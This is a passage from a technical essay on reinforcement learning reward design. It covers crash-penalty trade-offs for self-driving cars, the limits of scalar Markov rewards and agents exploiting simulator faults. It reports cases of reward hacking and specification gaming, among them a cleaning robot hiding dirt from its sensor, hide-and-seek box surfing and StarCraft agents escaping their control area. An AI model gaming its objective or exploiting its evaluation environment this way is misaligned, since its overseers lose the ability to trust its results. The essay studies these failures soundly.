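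At this indifference point there are $p/(1-p)$ safe trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds another half. If a trip is $L$ km long, the distance per crash is

$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

In the lecture's example, $p$ is 50/60, so driving breaks even with parking at five safe trips per crash.

Now take a 10 km trip that pays 1 per km, with a penalty $c$ for a crash. Crashing halfway returns 5 − c, parking returns 0 and arriving returns 10. Then

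$$p = \frac{c-5}{c+5}, \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{c-5}{10}, \qquad D = \left(\frac{c-5}{10} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times 10 = c$$

If the car gets a reward of 1 per kilometre, driving scores higher than parking whenever the average distance between crashes, in kilometres, is greater than the crash penalty. A penalty of 10 therefore favours driving for any car that crashes less than once every 10 km. To favour driving only when the car crashes less than once every million km, the designer needs a penalty of about 1,000,000. The length of the trip makes no difference, because the penalty only has to cancel the reward the car collects between crashes.

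By this test, a crash every 0.11 km is acceptable under the intersection reward, and a crash every 1.02 km under the crowd reward. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. They multiplied the crash risk of drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre, by 37 to estimate their risk when drunk. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards.

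### The car that never moves

A huge penalty for crashing, however, may teach the car never to move. Early in training, a car may crash every 100 metres. With a reward of 1 per km, it gets 0.1 between crashes and then loses a million, so it does far better by parking. Once it has learned to park, it no longer gets the driving experience it needs to improve. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents whose only reward was a penalty for collisions tended to stay still or move at close to zero speed. That case is extreme because the agents got no reward for progress, but *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) also warns that an agent may settle on staying stationary if progress has the lowest weight.

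Knox and colleagues think designers can overcome this by starting with a policy that already drives fairly well or by making the penalty lenient for a while. How lenient it must be depends on how well the car currently drives. In the 10 km example, a car that crashes every 2 km does better by driving than by parking only if the penalty is below 2. Once it can drive 1,000 km between crashes, the penalty can be nearly 1,000. A penalty that suits a car still learning to drive is therefore much too low for one that drives well. Knox and colleagues propose setting the true reward according to the risk people would accept and keeping it fixed, while the training penalty starts low and rises to its true value as the policy improves. The leniency is then a form of shaping, separate from the true reward, and stops affecting which policy is best once it ends.

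*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses a similar schedule. A variable ρ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The method multiplies the penalties for collisions and leaving the road by 1 + (λ − 1)ρ, so they grow to λ times their starting value. It multiplies the reward for progress by 1 − ρ, so that reward falls to zero. The designer still has to choose λ.

Very large penalties can also lose their intended effect because some training code clips every reward to a fixed range to keep learning stable. Knox warns about this in the lecture, using the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the code clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

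### Where the weights come from

A reinforcement learning algorithm will optimise a reward whether the crash penalty is 10 or 1,000,000. The right penalty depends on how often people crash, how serious the crashes are, and how much risk passengers, pedestrians, regulators and others will accept, so skill with the algorithm is not enough to choose it. Knox and colleagues point out that these groups' interests, and the weight each deserves, vary with the region and even with a single car's situation. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that none of the papers it covers adapted the reward to the driving context.

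Even progress toward the destination is hard to reward correctly. Suppose one car always stops halfway, and another completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. A reward proportional to distance scores them equally, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their commutes. The right penalty for dropping a passenger off short of the destination depends on the passenger's plans. Someone going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may just want a snack.

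Comfort depends on facts about people too. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained cars in CARLA and in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded human driving. In nuPlan, they used limits derived from human drivers and counted braking harder than 4.05 m/s² as uncomfortable. They had no such data for CARLA's cars, so they set a deliberately loose limit of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. They acknowledge that the resulting driving might not be comfortable in a real car.

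Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would let designers add outcomes up without weights. Monetary values already exist for some outcomes. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, which prices small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, a reward based on that figure would break even at one death per 11.6 million km. People can argue about whether that rate is too high or too low without knowing any reinforcement learning.

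Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward of this kind for a simulated truck from realistic revenues and costs, such as energy and labour. They also tried weighting and normalising the terms during training. These adjustments change how much each term counts relative to its monetary value, so a designer who uses them should still judge the final policy by the original revenues and costs.

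### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Many recent rewards resemble the ones that Knox and colleagues criticised. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists collision penalties, speed and distance from the lane centre among the most common terms. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) averages terms for speed, lane position and steering at each step, and subtracts 10 for an accident. If each term is at most 1, ten good steps can offset the accident. The two fixed rewards in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) have the same settings for reaching the goal but weight collisions at 0.5 and 3, although a crash does the same harm under both.

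*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) drops reward shaping and gives 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. But cars in that simulator can keep driving after a crash, so a car that hits another vehicle once and still reaches the goal gets 0.25, which is more than it would get for staying parked. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) ranks safety above progress, which avoids having to set a numerical trade-off between crashes and progress.

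Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the Knox study, made a larger change. They started from an earlier reward function, called Roach, that gave cars points for matching a desired speed, which was zero at a red light. CARLA's lights are red for long periods and green only briefly, so some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. The new reward function gives points only for completing the route, up to a total of 100. Lesser faults such as speeding reduce the points, and a collision ends the run.

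The final system scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, against 22 for Roach with its original training settings. Much of that gain came from 30 times as much training data. With equal data and the better of two batch sizes for each reward, the score was 38 under the new reward and 34 under the Roach reward. The new reward's main advantage was that it allowed training with larger batches, and so with more data. Under the Roach reward, larger batches reduced the score from 34 to 2.

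The new reward still penalizes crashes only lightly. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1, so crashing halfway returns 50 − 1 = 49, while parking returns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept this penalty small so that the agent would not lose reward by starting to drive. Knox and colleagues would allow such leniency early in training, but here it is permanent.

Sisask and colleagues also set small penalties for crashes. Their heaviest penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 2, which a car can earn back by reaching eight waypoints, or in about 40 seconds of driving. Their reward closely follows that of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated km between collisions or departures from the road. So a small crash penalty does not necessarily produce a car that crashes often. In ordinary traffic, a skilled driver can usually avoid a crash without giving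 up much progress. If a crash ends the run, the car also loses the reward it would have earned later.

The weight matters more when driving safely takes longer, for example behind a slow vehicle on a two-lane road. In the CARLA tests by Sisask and colleagues, their better model collided with other vehicles 15 times, including three times while overtaking in the oncoming lane. Finding out whether the low penalty caused these collisions would require training the same model with a higher penalty.

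## What a single reward number cannot express

Some intentions cannot be expressed as a single reward number at each step, however much the designer knows about the task. Choosing the weights for a reward function, such as one for driving, is already hard, and in these cases no set of weights is right.

### The reward hypothesis and its conditions

In 2004, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which goals satisfy it in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They treat a goal as a set of preferences between options, each either a run or a gamble over runs, such as run A with probability 0.3 and run B otherwise. A reward on the agent's latest experience can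 express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | A goal that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, if only as equally good | Justice and mercy, for someone who has no way to weigh them |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice does not change the choice | A limit on the average number of breakages |
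| Continuity | Some gamble between a better and a worse option is exactly as good as any option in between | Safety first, whatever the cost in progress |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two runs may weaken a preference between them but not reverse it | The same action in both states |

The first four are the classical conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern for rational choice under uncertainty. (Continuity guarantees the kind of break-even probability that Knox and colleagues calculated for crashes.) If a goal meets these four, every whole run $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and pursuing the goal means maximising expected utility. The fifth condition is new. If $t$ is a step and A and B are two ways for the run to continue, it requires

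$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

The utility of a run then splits into a reward for the first step and a discounted utility for the rest:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the usual return, except that the discount factor may differ from step to step.

A goal that meets only the first four conditions can still be expressed with one number per step, but that number must depend on the whole history. When step $t$ follows history $h$, the agent can receive the resulting change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, as its reward. An ordinary reward function can therefore fail to express a goal either because it ignores history or because no single number per step would be enough even if it took the full history into account.

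The conditions exclude some reasonable goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a reward function rules out values that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. Psychologists have also shown repeatedly that people's choices violate the classical conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is fair, but their theorem still covers only goals that someone can state consistently.

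### The same action in both states

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from what a designer might ask for. They defined a task in three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must score higher than every other policy
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, for example one that puts reaching the goal safely within 30 steps first and reaching a halfway point within 20 steps second

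For each definition, they found tasks that no reward on states and actions can express. In the simplest, an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, which are the two states. In each room it presses a left or right button, and either button sends it to the other room. The designer wants it to press the same button in both rooms and doesn't mind which.

Let the rewards be $x_L$ and $x_R$ in the first room and $y_L$ and $y_R$ in the second. A policy that presses $a$ in the first room and $b$ in the second has the return

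$$G(a,b) = x_a + \gamma y_b + \gamma^2 x_a + \gamma^3 y_b + \dots = \frac{x_a + \gamma y_b}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

It follows that

$$G(L,L) + G(R,R) = G(L,R) + G(R,L)$$

because each side contains each of the four rewards once. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. The designer can pay for pressing left in both rooms, but then always pressing right comes last, below the two policies the designer wanted to exclude. (Abel and colleagues actually use the task of pressing a different button in each room. Swapping the labels in one room turns it into this one.)

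The task fails the fifth condition because changing the first press reverses which choice is better in the next room. Left is better after a left press but worse after a right press. The same reversal happens on a grid if the task is always to move in the same direction and the state includes only the agent's position.

Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose tasks at random, though, so we can infer little from this about how often a real task is inexpressible.

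If the designer has a complete description of a small environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action, then solves the resulting inequalities. Even then, the reward may not transfer to other environments, because Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

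### Trade-offs, caution and a way back

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three kinds of task that people ask for. The paper requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one.

Multi-objective tasks are the first kind that a single reward can fail to express. Suppose a pump can supply two villages. Sending all the water to one village gives it 10 units and the other 0. Switching between them wastes water and gives each 4. The designer cares about whichever village gets less, so she prefers sharing to either extreme. With weights $w$ and $1-w$ on the two supplies, sharing scores 4 and the extremes score $10w$ and $10(1-w)$. One of these is always at least 5, so no weights rank sharing above both extremes. Skalse and Abate prove that if any reward on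 states and actions expresses a multi-objective task, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards also does. No reward on states and actions can therefore express the designer's preference.

(If only averages matter, picking a village at random at the start and staying with it is better still, since each village then gets 5 on average. Equal weights do give that policy the top score, but they give the same score to supplying the first village alone.)

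A weighted reward also cannot fully express strict priorities. If safety always comes first, no amount of progress makes up for even the smallest loss of safety, but any choice of weights sets a rate at which progress does make up for it. The driving method in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* ranks safety above progress, which a weighted reward can only approximate.

The second kind of task involves caution. Skalse and Abate give the example of a policy that reliably earns 5 and another that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The second has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many people would choose the first. Economists model this caution by taking a function of total earnings that flattens out, such as the square root. An agent that has earned nothing so far should then take the safe 5, because √5 ≈ 2.24 is more than ½√11 ≈ 1.66. An agent that has already earned 100 should gamble, because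 √105 ≈ 10.25 is less than ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.27. The right action depends on past earnings, which the state usually doesn't record.

Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, no reward on states and actions can make the return equal to the square root of another reward's return on every conceivable trajectory. The same holds for any transformation that does more than rescale and shift the return. Such a reward can exist in an environment that branches like a tree, where only one route leads to each state and the state therefore identifies the history, but the designer would have to know that environment in detail to write it. A designer can still set a large penalty for crashes, but this makes one outcome worse without making the agent cautious about its total return.

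Tasks of the third kind, which Skalse and Abate call modal, depend on what the agent could have done. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to where it started, whether or not it ever does. A designer can list the rooms in one building that have no way back and penalise entering them, but the list would be wrong for another building, and making a new one requires the kind of map that reinforcement learning is supposed to do without. The instruction is still sensible, because a simulator may underestimate a danger, and a robot that avoids places from which it could quickly get into trouble has some margin for that error.

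### The dispute over "Reward is Enough"

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) argue in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward is sufficient to explain intelligence and to build artificial general intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept a role for reward but reject the idea that a single number can represent it.

According to Silver and colleagues, a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weights can express only linear trade-offs, not strict priorities. The pump example supports their objection. A single number can make an agent as cautious as the square root requires, but only if the reward can depend on the run so far, for example by giving the agent the square root of the total at the end. Even then, a single number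 cannot express strict priorities or limits on averages.

Silver and colleagues also regard multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning as special cases, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover them. Vamplew and colleagues argue instead that a list of rewards is the general case, because a single reward is a list with one entry. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show which approach learns better.

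Another premise is that even a simple reward could produce general intelligence in a rich enough world. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might come to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company. Vamplew and colleagues think this closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They object to building such an agent, but their objection does not refute the premise. More usefully for a designer, they add that the existence of a reward for some behaviour does not mean that anyone can write it down.

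The two sides also disagree about animals. Silver and colleagues suggest that a squirrel's abilities might all serve one reward, such as survival time. Vamplew and colleagues say that evolution selects for reproduction, but animals pursue food, water, company and relief from pain separately. They add that an animal's brain values food more highly when the animal is hungry. This is weak evidence against a single reward, since one reward function can give more reward for food when the agent is hungry, as long as hunger is part of the state. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal goals, as animals did under evolution, but they think it more practical to build the goals in.

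Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward can account for learning and imitation, two of the abilities that Silver and colleagues list, but they doubt that it accounts for adapting to new priorities. An agent that has only received a combined score has no basis for changing its behavior when the weights on the score's components change. An agent that receives the components separately can learn about each and adapt almost immediately. This advantage holds even for tasks that a weighted sum expresses perfectly.

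### Memory, several rewards and limits

When an ordinary reward is not enough, a designer can use a reward machine, which makes rewards depend on what has happened so far. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues published the idea in 2018. A reward machine has a few stages and rules for moving between them, and the reward for an action depends on the current stage. For the two rooms, three stages are enough: no press yet, left pressed last, and right pressed last. The machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its last press. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that in a two-state world of this sort, reward machines can express an ordering of the policies that ordinary rewards cannot.

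The agent must also be able to see the stage, or the same press in the same room will seem to be rewarded at random. A reward that depends on the full history would be even more flexible, but the number of possible histories doubles with every press and passes a million after 20 presses. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A reward machine stays small because the designer decides in advance which parts of the history it tracks.

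Two separate rewards can also solve the two-room task. One gives 1 for pressing left in the first room and −1 for pressing left in the second, the other gives the opposite, and an acceptable policy must average at least zero on both. Always pressing left and always pressing right each average zero on both rewards, while each mixed policy is negative on one of them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that never act at random, some list of rewards can pick out that set, but it gives no algorithm for checking whether a particular list works.

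Somebody still has to decide how the rewards trade off. Vamplew and colleagues propose that the agent learn a policy for every plausible trade-off, so that people can choose one and revise the choice after seeing the results. This takes more training, but comparing behaviours is easier than comparing reward weights. Using several rewards also removes some mathematical guarantees. When several agents interact in a simple game, a stable combination of strategies (a Nash equilibrium) always exists if each agent has one reward, but may not exist if each has several.

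The third option is to impose a hard constraint, maximising one return while keeping the average of another within a limit. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) proposes constraints as a more direct way to specify behaviour. A designer can require that a delivery robot break something on at most one trip in ten, without having to decide how much reward to subtract for each breakage.

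Limits on averages can reverse a choice for irrelevant reasons. Say the robot can work fast, earning 10 per trip and breaking something on 20% of trips, or slowly, earning 5 and breaking nothing. The fast policy exceeds the limit, so the slow one wins. If customers cancel half of all trips at random, the fast policy breaks something on 10% of trips, which is within the limit. It earns 5 on average, while the slow one earns 2.5, so the fast one wins. The cancellations reverse the choice without affecting how the robot handles parcels. This violates independence, so no single reward can reproduce the constraint. Designers should also be wary of such limits because an agent can stay within them by being reckless on some trips and careful on others.

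### A penalty in the cleaning gridworld

Osei applied the idea to the simulated cleaning robot that hid dirt under rugs. The robot now incurs a cost of 1 each time it covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still holding dirt when the run ends. Any dirt that has disappeared from the sensor's view is under a rug, in the bin or in the robot's grip, so in every run

$$\text{rise in the sensor's count} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

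If the designer caps the cost at $K$, deliveries can't fall below the rise in the count minus $K$. Osei proved this bound, which a robot that does nothing would also satisfy, but did not train a robot with a cap. The experiment instead subtracted twice the cost from the training reward. Apart from the guidance on where to move, that reward adds up to deliveries minus cost, by the equation above. The robot therefore still trained on a single-number reward, but one that counted deliveries. Osei stresses that the robot never received the true reward, but a designer who can detect covered and undelivered dirt has enough information to count deliveries.

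The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, where the original had delivered none. Both finished with a sensor count of 23. Osei describes the new policy as free of abandoned dirt, but its reported cost of 1 means that it was holding a third piece when time ran out. (The original robot's figures don't quite agree either. A count of 23 is a rise of 3 from the starting 20, and Osei lists a rise of 2.)

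The penalty may not fully explain the improvement. The new robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 recorded runs of a hand-written policy that delivers dirt properly. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote those recordings, and deliveries fell back towards the original robot's level. All of these results come from one fixed layout.

### Expressible tasks with the wrong reward

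A single reward number can express the cleaning task exactly, with one point per delivery, and it can also express finishing a boat race. More generally, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that a reward of +1 for the action a policy would take and −1 for any other makes that policy optimal, provided it is deterministic and needs no memory. Writing such a reward requires knowing the right action in every state, which leaves nothing to learn. Still, this construction means that the impossibility results concern richer demands, such as ranking imperfect policies or accepting a whole set of them.

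Designers can find out which problem they have by asking why one run is better than another. If the answer depends on earlier events that the state leaves out, the reward needs a record of those events. If it involves strict priorities, averages over many runs or what the agent could have done, rewriting the formula may never be enough. Otherwise, a correct reward exists, and a bad result means that someone wrote the wrong one or that training failed.

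People easily write the wrong reward function. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of three tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and asked them to specify each task in two ways. For a goal, participants listed the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking each action while each fact holds. Every task could be expressed in both forms. The researchers then computed the best behaviour under each reward table and compared it with the video.

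| Version of the study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Videos also show facts becoming false, 5 people | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions, 15 people | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

In the main study, most of the faulty goals included a condition that was true only during the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it puts down at the end. Once the videos showed facts becoming false, the two methods performed about equally well. The standard for "correct" is also lenient. A reward passes if it ranks the behaviour in the video among the best, so a table of zeros would pass because it makes every behaviour equally good. Four of the 21 correct rewards in the main study allowed behaviours other than the intended one.

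About 87% of participants found goals easier to specify than rewards, and specifying goals took them roughly half as long. A separate group of 15 predicted behaviour from finished specifications, and 93% of their answers were right for goals and 91% for rewards, so reading a reward was much easier than writing one. Rani and colleagues call the findings preliminary. Each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and involved no randomness.

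## Faults in the simulator

A correct reward function can still train the wrong behaviour if the simulator allows something impossible in the real world. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They blame incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, and call the general problem a failure of abstraction. Every simulator leaves out most of the world, and its designer assumes, often without noticing, that the missing details don't matter.

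### Why training finds the faults

People playing a game usually respect rules that nobody programmed, such as treating walls as solid. But as Dharna and colleagues point out, only programmed rules constrain an agent. If a simulated wall lets objects through at one particular angle, an agent that tries enough angles will find the gap. If going through the wall earns more reward, training will make the agent do it more often.

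There is also a statistical reason, which applies even when the errors are small and favour no policy in particular. Write a policy's return in the simulator as

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the return the policy would earn in the real world and $e(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy. Suppose a designer compares 100 policies that are all really worth 10, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy picked at random scores 10 on average. But the designer picks the highest score, and the largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 on average, so the winner scores about 12.5 and is still worth 10. With 10 policies the winner would score about 11.5, and with 10,000 about 13.9.

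*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect simulation optimization bias and derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi \hat J(\pi)\big] \;\ge\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\hat J(\pi)\big] = \max_\pi J(\pi)$$

On average, then, the best simulated score is at least as high as the real return of the best policy, and usually higher.

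Choosing by simulated score still helps if the policies differ in quality. If their real returns also vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores about 13.5 and has a real return of about 11.8, so half of its lead over the average policy is error.

Errors that follow a bell curve are a mild case. If another policy has a true value of 0 but exploits a bug that adds 20 to its score, it easily beats all the others. A simulator can be accurate almost everywhere and still have one large error in the agent's favour, which training will tend to find. Repeating the test in the same simulator won't expose the error, because the bug raises the score every time.

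### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with boxes and ramps that they could move or lock in place. After a preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 at each step if all of them were hidden and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. This reward is hard to fault, since it more or less defines the game.

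Dharna and colleagues report that early versions of the arena had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside it.

According to Quanta Magazine, Baker and colleagues expected the agents to chase, hide and build forts. The hiders were building forts after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena first. The researchers thought this would be the last new strategy. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort.

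The ride worked because an agent could move by applying a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. If the agent held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. The hiders exploited another fault by pushing ramps into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which sent the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

The reward showed little of this. When two learning teams compete, their rewards can stay level while both improve, and the hiders' reward was still falling after they had found a defence against the box riders. The researchers also tracked how far objects moved, but the new strategy showed up only as a slight increase in box movement. Box riding is obvious in a recording of a game, but an inspection after 110 million games would have found none.

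Baker and colleagues did not need to repair this fault, because the hiders learned to lock every box before building. They count riding on boxes among their six stages of strategy, and later list it among the "unwanted behaviours" that exploit small inaccuracies. Both descriptions are fair, because the ride was a good result for a study of whether competition keeps producing new strategies, but would be useless to someone training a robot to move real boxes. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says in its own account that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in ways the builders did not intend.

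### A height limit and a border

Simulated walking robots usually train under a rule that ends the run when the torso drops below a set height. The rule saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because the penalties a robot would collect while thrashing on the floor would obscure the value of the good steps it took before falling.

Batra and colleagues removed the limit from a humanoid robot to see what else it could do. Their algorithm looked for a fast gait for every possible share of time that each foot could spend on the ground. They had assumed that a share of zero for both feet was impossible, so they noticed when the search found a gait for that case. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with almost no foot contact. Restoring the limit would also have ruled out other unusual gaits, including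 any useful ones. Nothing in their account, as Dharna and colleagues give it, suggests that the physics was wrong, and earlier robots hadn't tried this gait because the limit prevented it.

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where agents also learned to let enemy shields regrow, the fault lay in the handover of units between the agents and the game's built-in AI. The designers assumed that the agents would control their units throughout a battle. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that rewards were rising and training seemed to be on course. When the team looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents were running out of the area in which they had control. Outside it, the built-in AI, which was a fairly good player, took over the units. The researchers changed the border to prevent this, but the agents had learned nothing about fighting while their rewards rose. Dharna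 and colleagues say this happened after the designers had fixed the shield problem. Foerster places it in the first experiments, which had no reward shaping, so it may have come earlier.

### Training inside a learned model

Simulators can be slow to write by hand and slow to run, so researchers also train neural networks to imitate an environment and let an agent practise inside the network. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a task based on the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random and trained a model on these runs to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

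In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. Neither trick works in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to situations unlike those in the recorded runs, and the model is often wrong about them because it has little relevant data. The controller could also read the model's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that disrupted the predictions.

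To remedy this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the model less predictable. The model gives probabilities for what comes next, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the simulation draws from them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the actual game.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
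| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In Doom, the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better than an agent acting at random, which survives about 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it hardly needed a trick to survive. At 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, with fireballs that moved erratically and sometimes killed the agent for no visible reason. The skills the controller learned there carried over well to Doom. At 1.30, the simulated game was harder still, and the controller's score in Doom was lower but varied much less from run to run.

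Anyone choosing among the five controllers by their scores in the model would have picked the one that performed worst in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test in Doom itself to find that 1.15 was the best setting, so the model reduced the need for the real environment but did not eliminate it.

### Earlier cases from simulated evolution

These problems are older than modern reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the highest-scoring candidates with small random changes.

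| Task | What evolved | The fault | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming creatures (Karl Sims, 1990s) | Rapid twitching of small body parts | Errors in calculating fast motion supplied free energy | Sims patched the simulator |
| Jumping creatures (Sims) | Knocking two of their own corners together | The collision code threw them into the air | Sims patched the simulator |
| Soft robots that move over ground | Tiny bodies that vibrated along | Small bodies got coarser time steps, sank into the ground and bounced out | More damping, a minimum body size and a new rule for time steps |
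| Braking aircraft on a carrier (Robert Feldt, 1997) | Enormous braking force | Numbers too large for the computer's memory rolled over to zero | Feldt developed ideas for testing software by evolution |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon (William Punch) | Every atom at the same point | The energy model did not rule this out | A patch, another impossible result, and the end of the collaboration |

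Feldt became suspicious because the task was hard and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He could find no error in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. In the carbon project, Punch's physicist partners could see immediately that the answer was impossible. They had supplied the energy model and considered it well tested.

### Patches and termination rules

A patch removes only a fault that somebody has already found. In the carbon project, the search went straight from one gap in the physics to another. Patches can also limit what the designer can study. The minimum body size for soft robots, for example, rules out all very small designs, including any that would have moved as intended. The designer must also retrain after a patch, because a policy that relied on the fault may not work without it.

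Termination rules such as the height limit also prevent agents from exploiting unknown faults, but only in regions the designer has closed off. An agent that never gets below a certain height can't exploit faults there. The designer still has to know which regions to close, and a height limit wouldn't help with a fault that lets a ramp pass through a wall.

### Randomised physics and ensembles

A designer can guard against simulator faults without finding each one by using domain randomisation, which draws quantities such as friction and mass at random from chosen ranges for each run. Suppose a trick earns a reward of 20 in a narrow band of friction that comes up in 5% of runs, and nothing otherwise. Its average return is 1, so a policy that does the task as intended and earns 10 at any friction scores higher.

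The selection effect shrinks for the same reason. If the designer scores each of the 100 equal policies by its average score across 25 simulators with independent errors, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to 0.2, and the winner scores about 10.5 instead of 12.5.

Varying a simulator does not remove an error that every version shares. Baker and colleagues changed the rooms and the number of agents and boxes from game to game, but they kept the same movement rule, and the seekers still exploited it by riding boxes. When the researchers reduced the variation, the agents went through fewer stages of strategy, so varying the layout seems to have made them more inventive without closing the loophole.

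*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes a trade-off in randomisation. A more accurate single simulator allows higher performance because the agent can specialise, but the resulting policy transfers less well because of the optimistic bias. Randomising over wide ranges makes the policy more robust, but it may have to act cautiously to allow for conditions that never occur.

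The designer therefore needs good ranges. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) writes the choice as one optimisation inside another:

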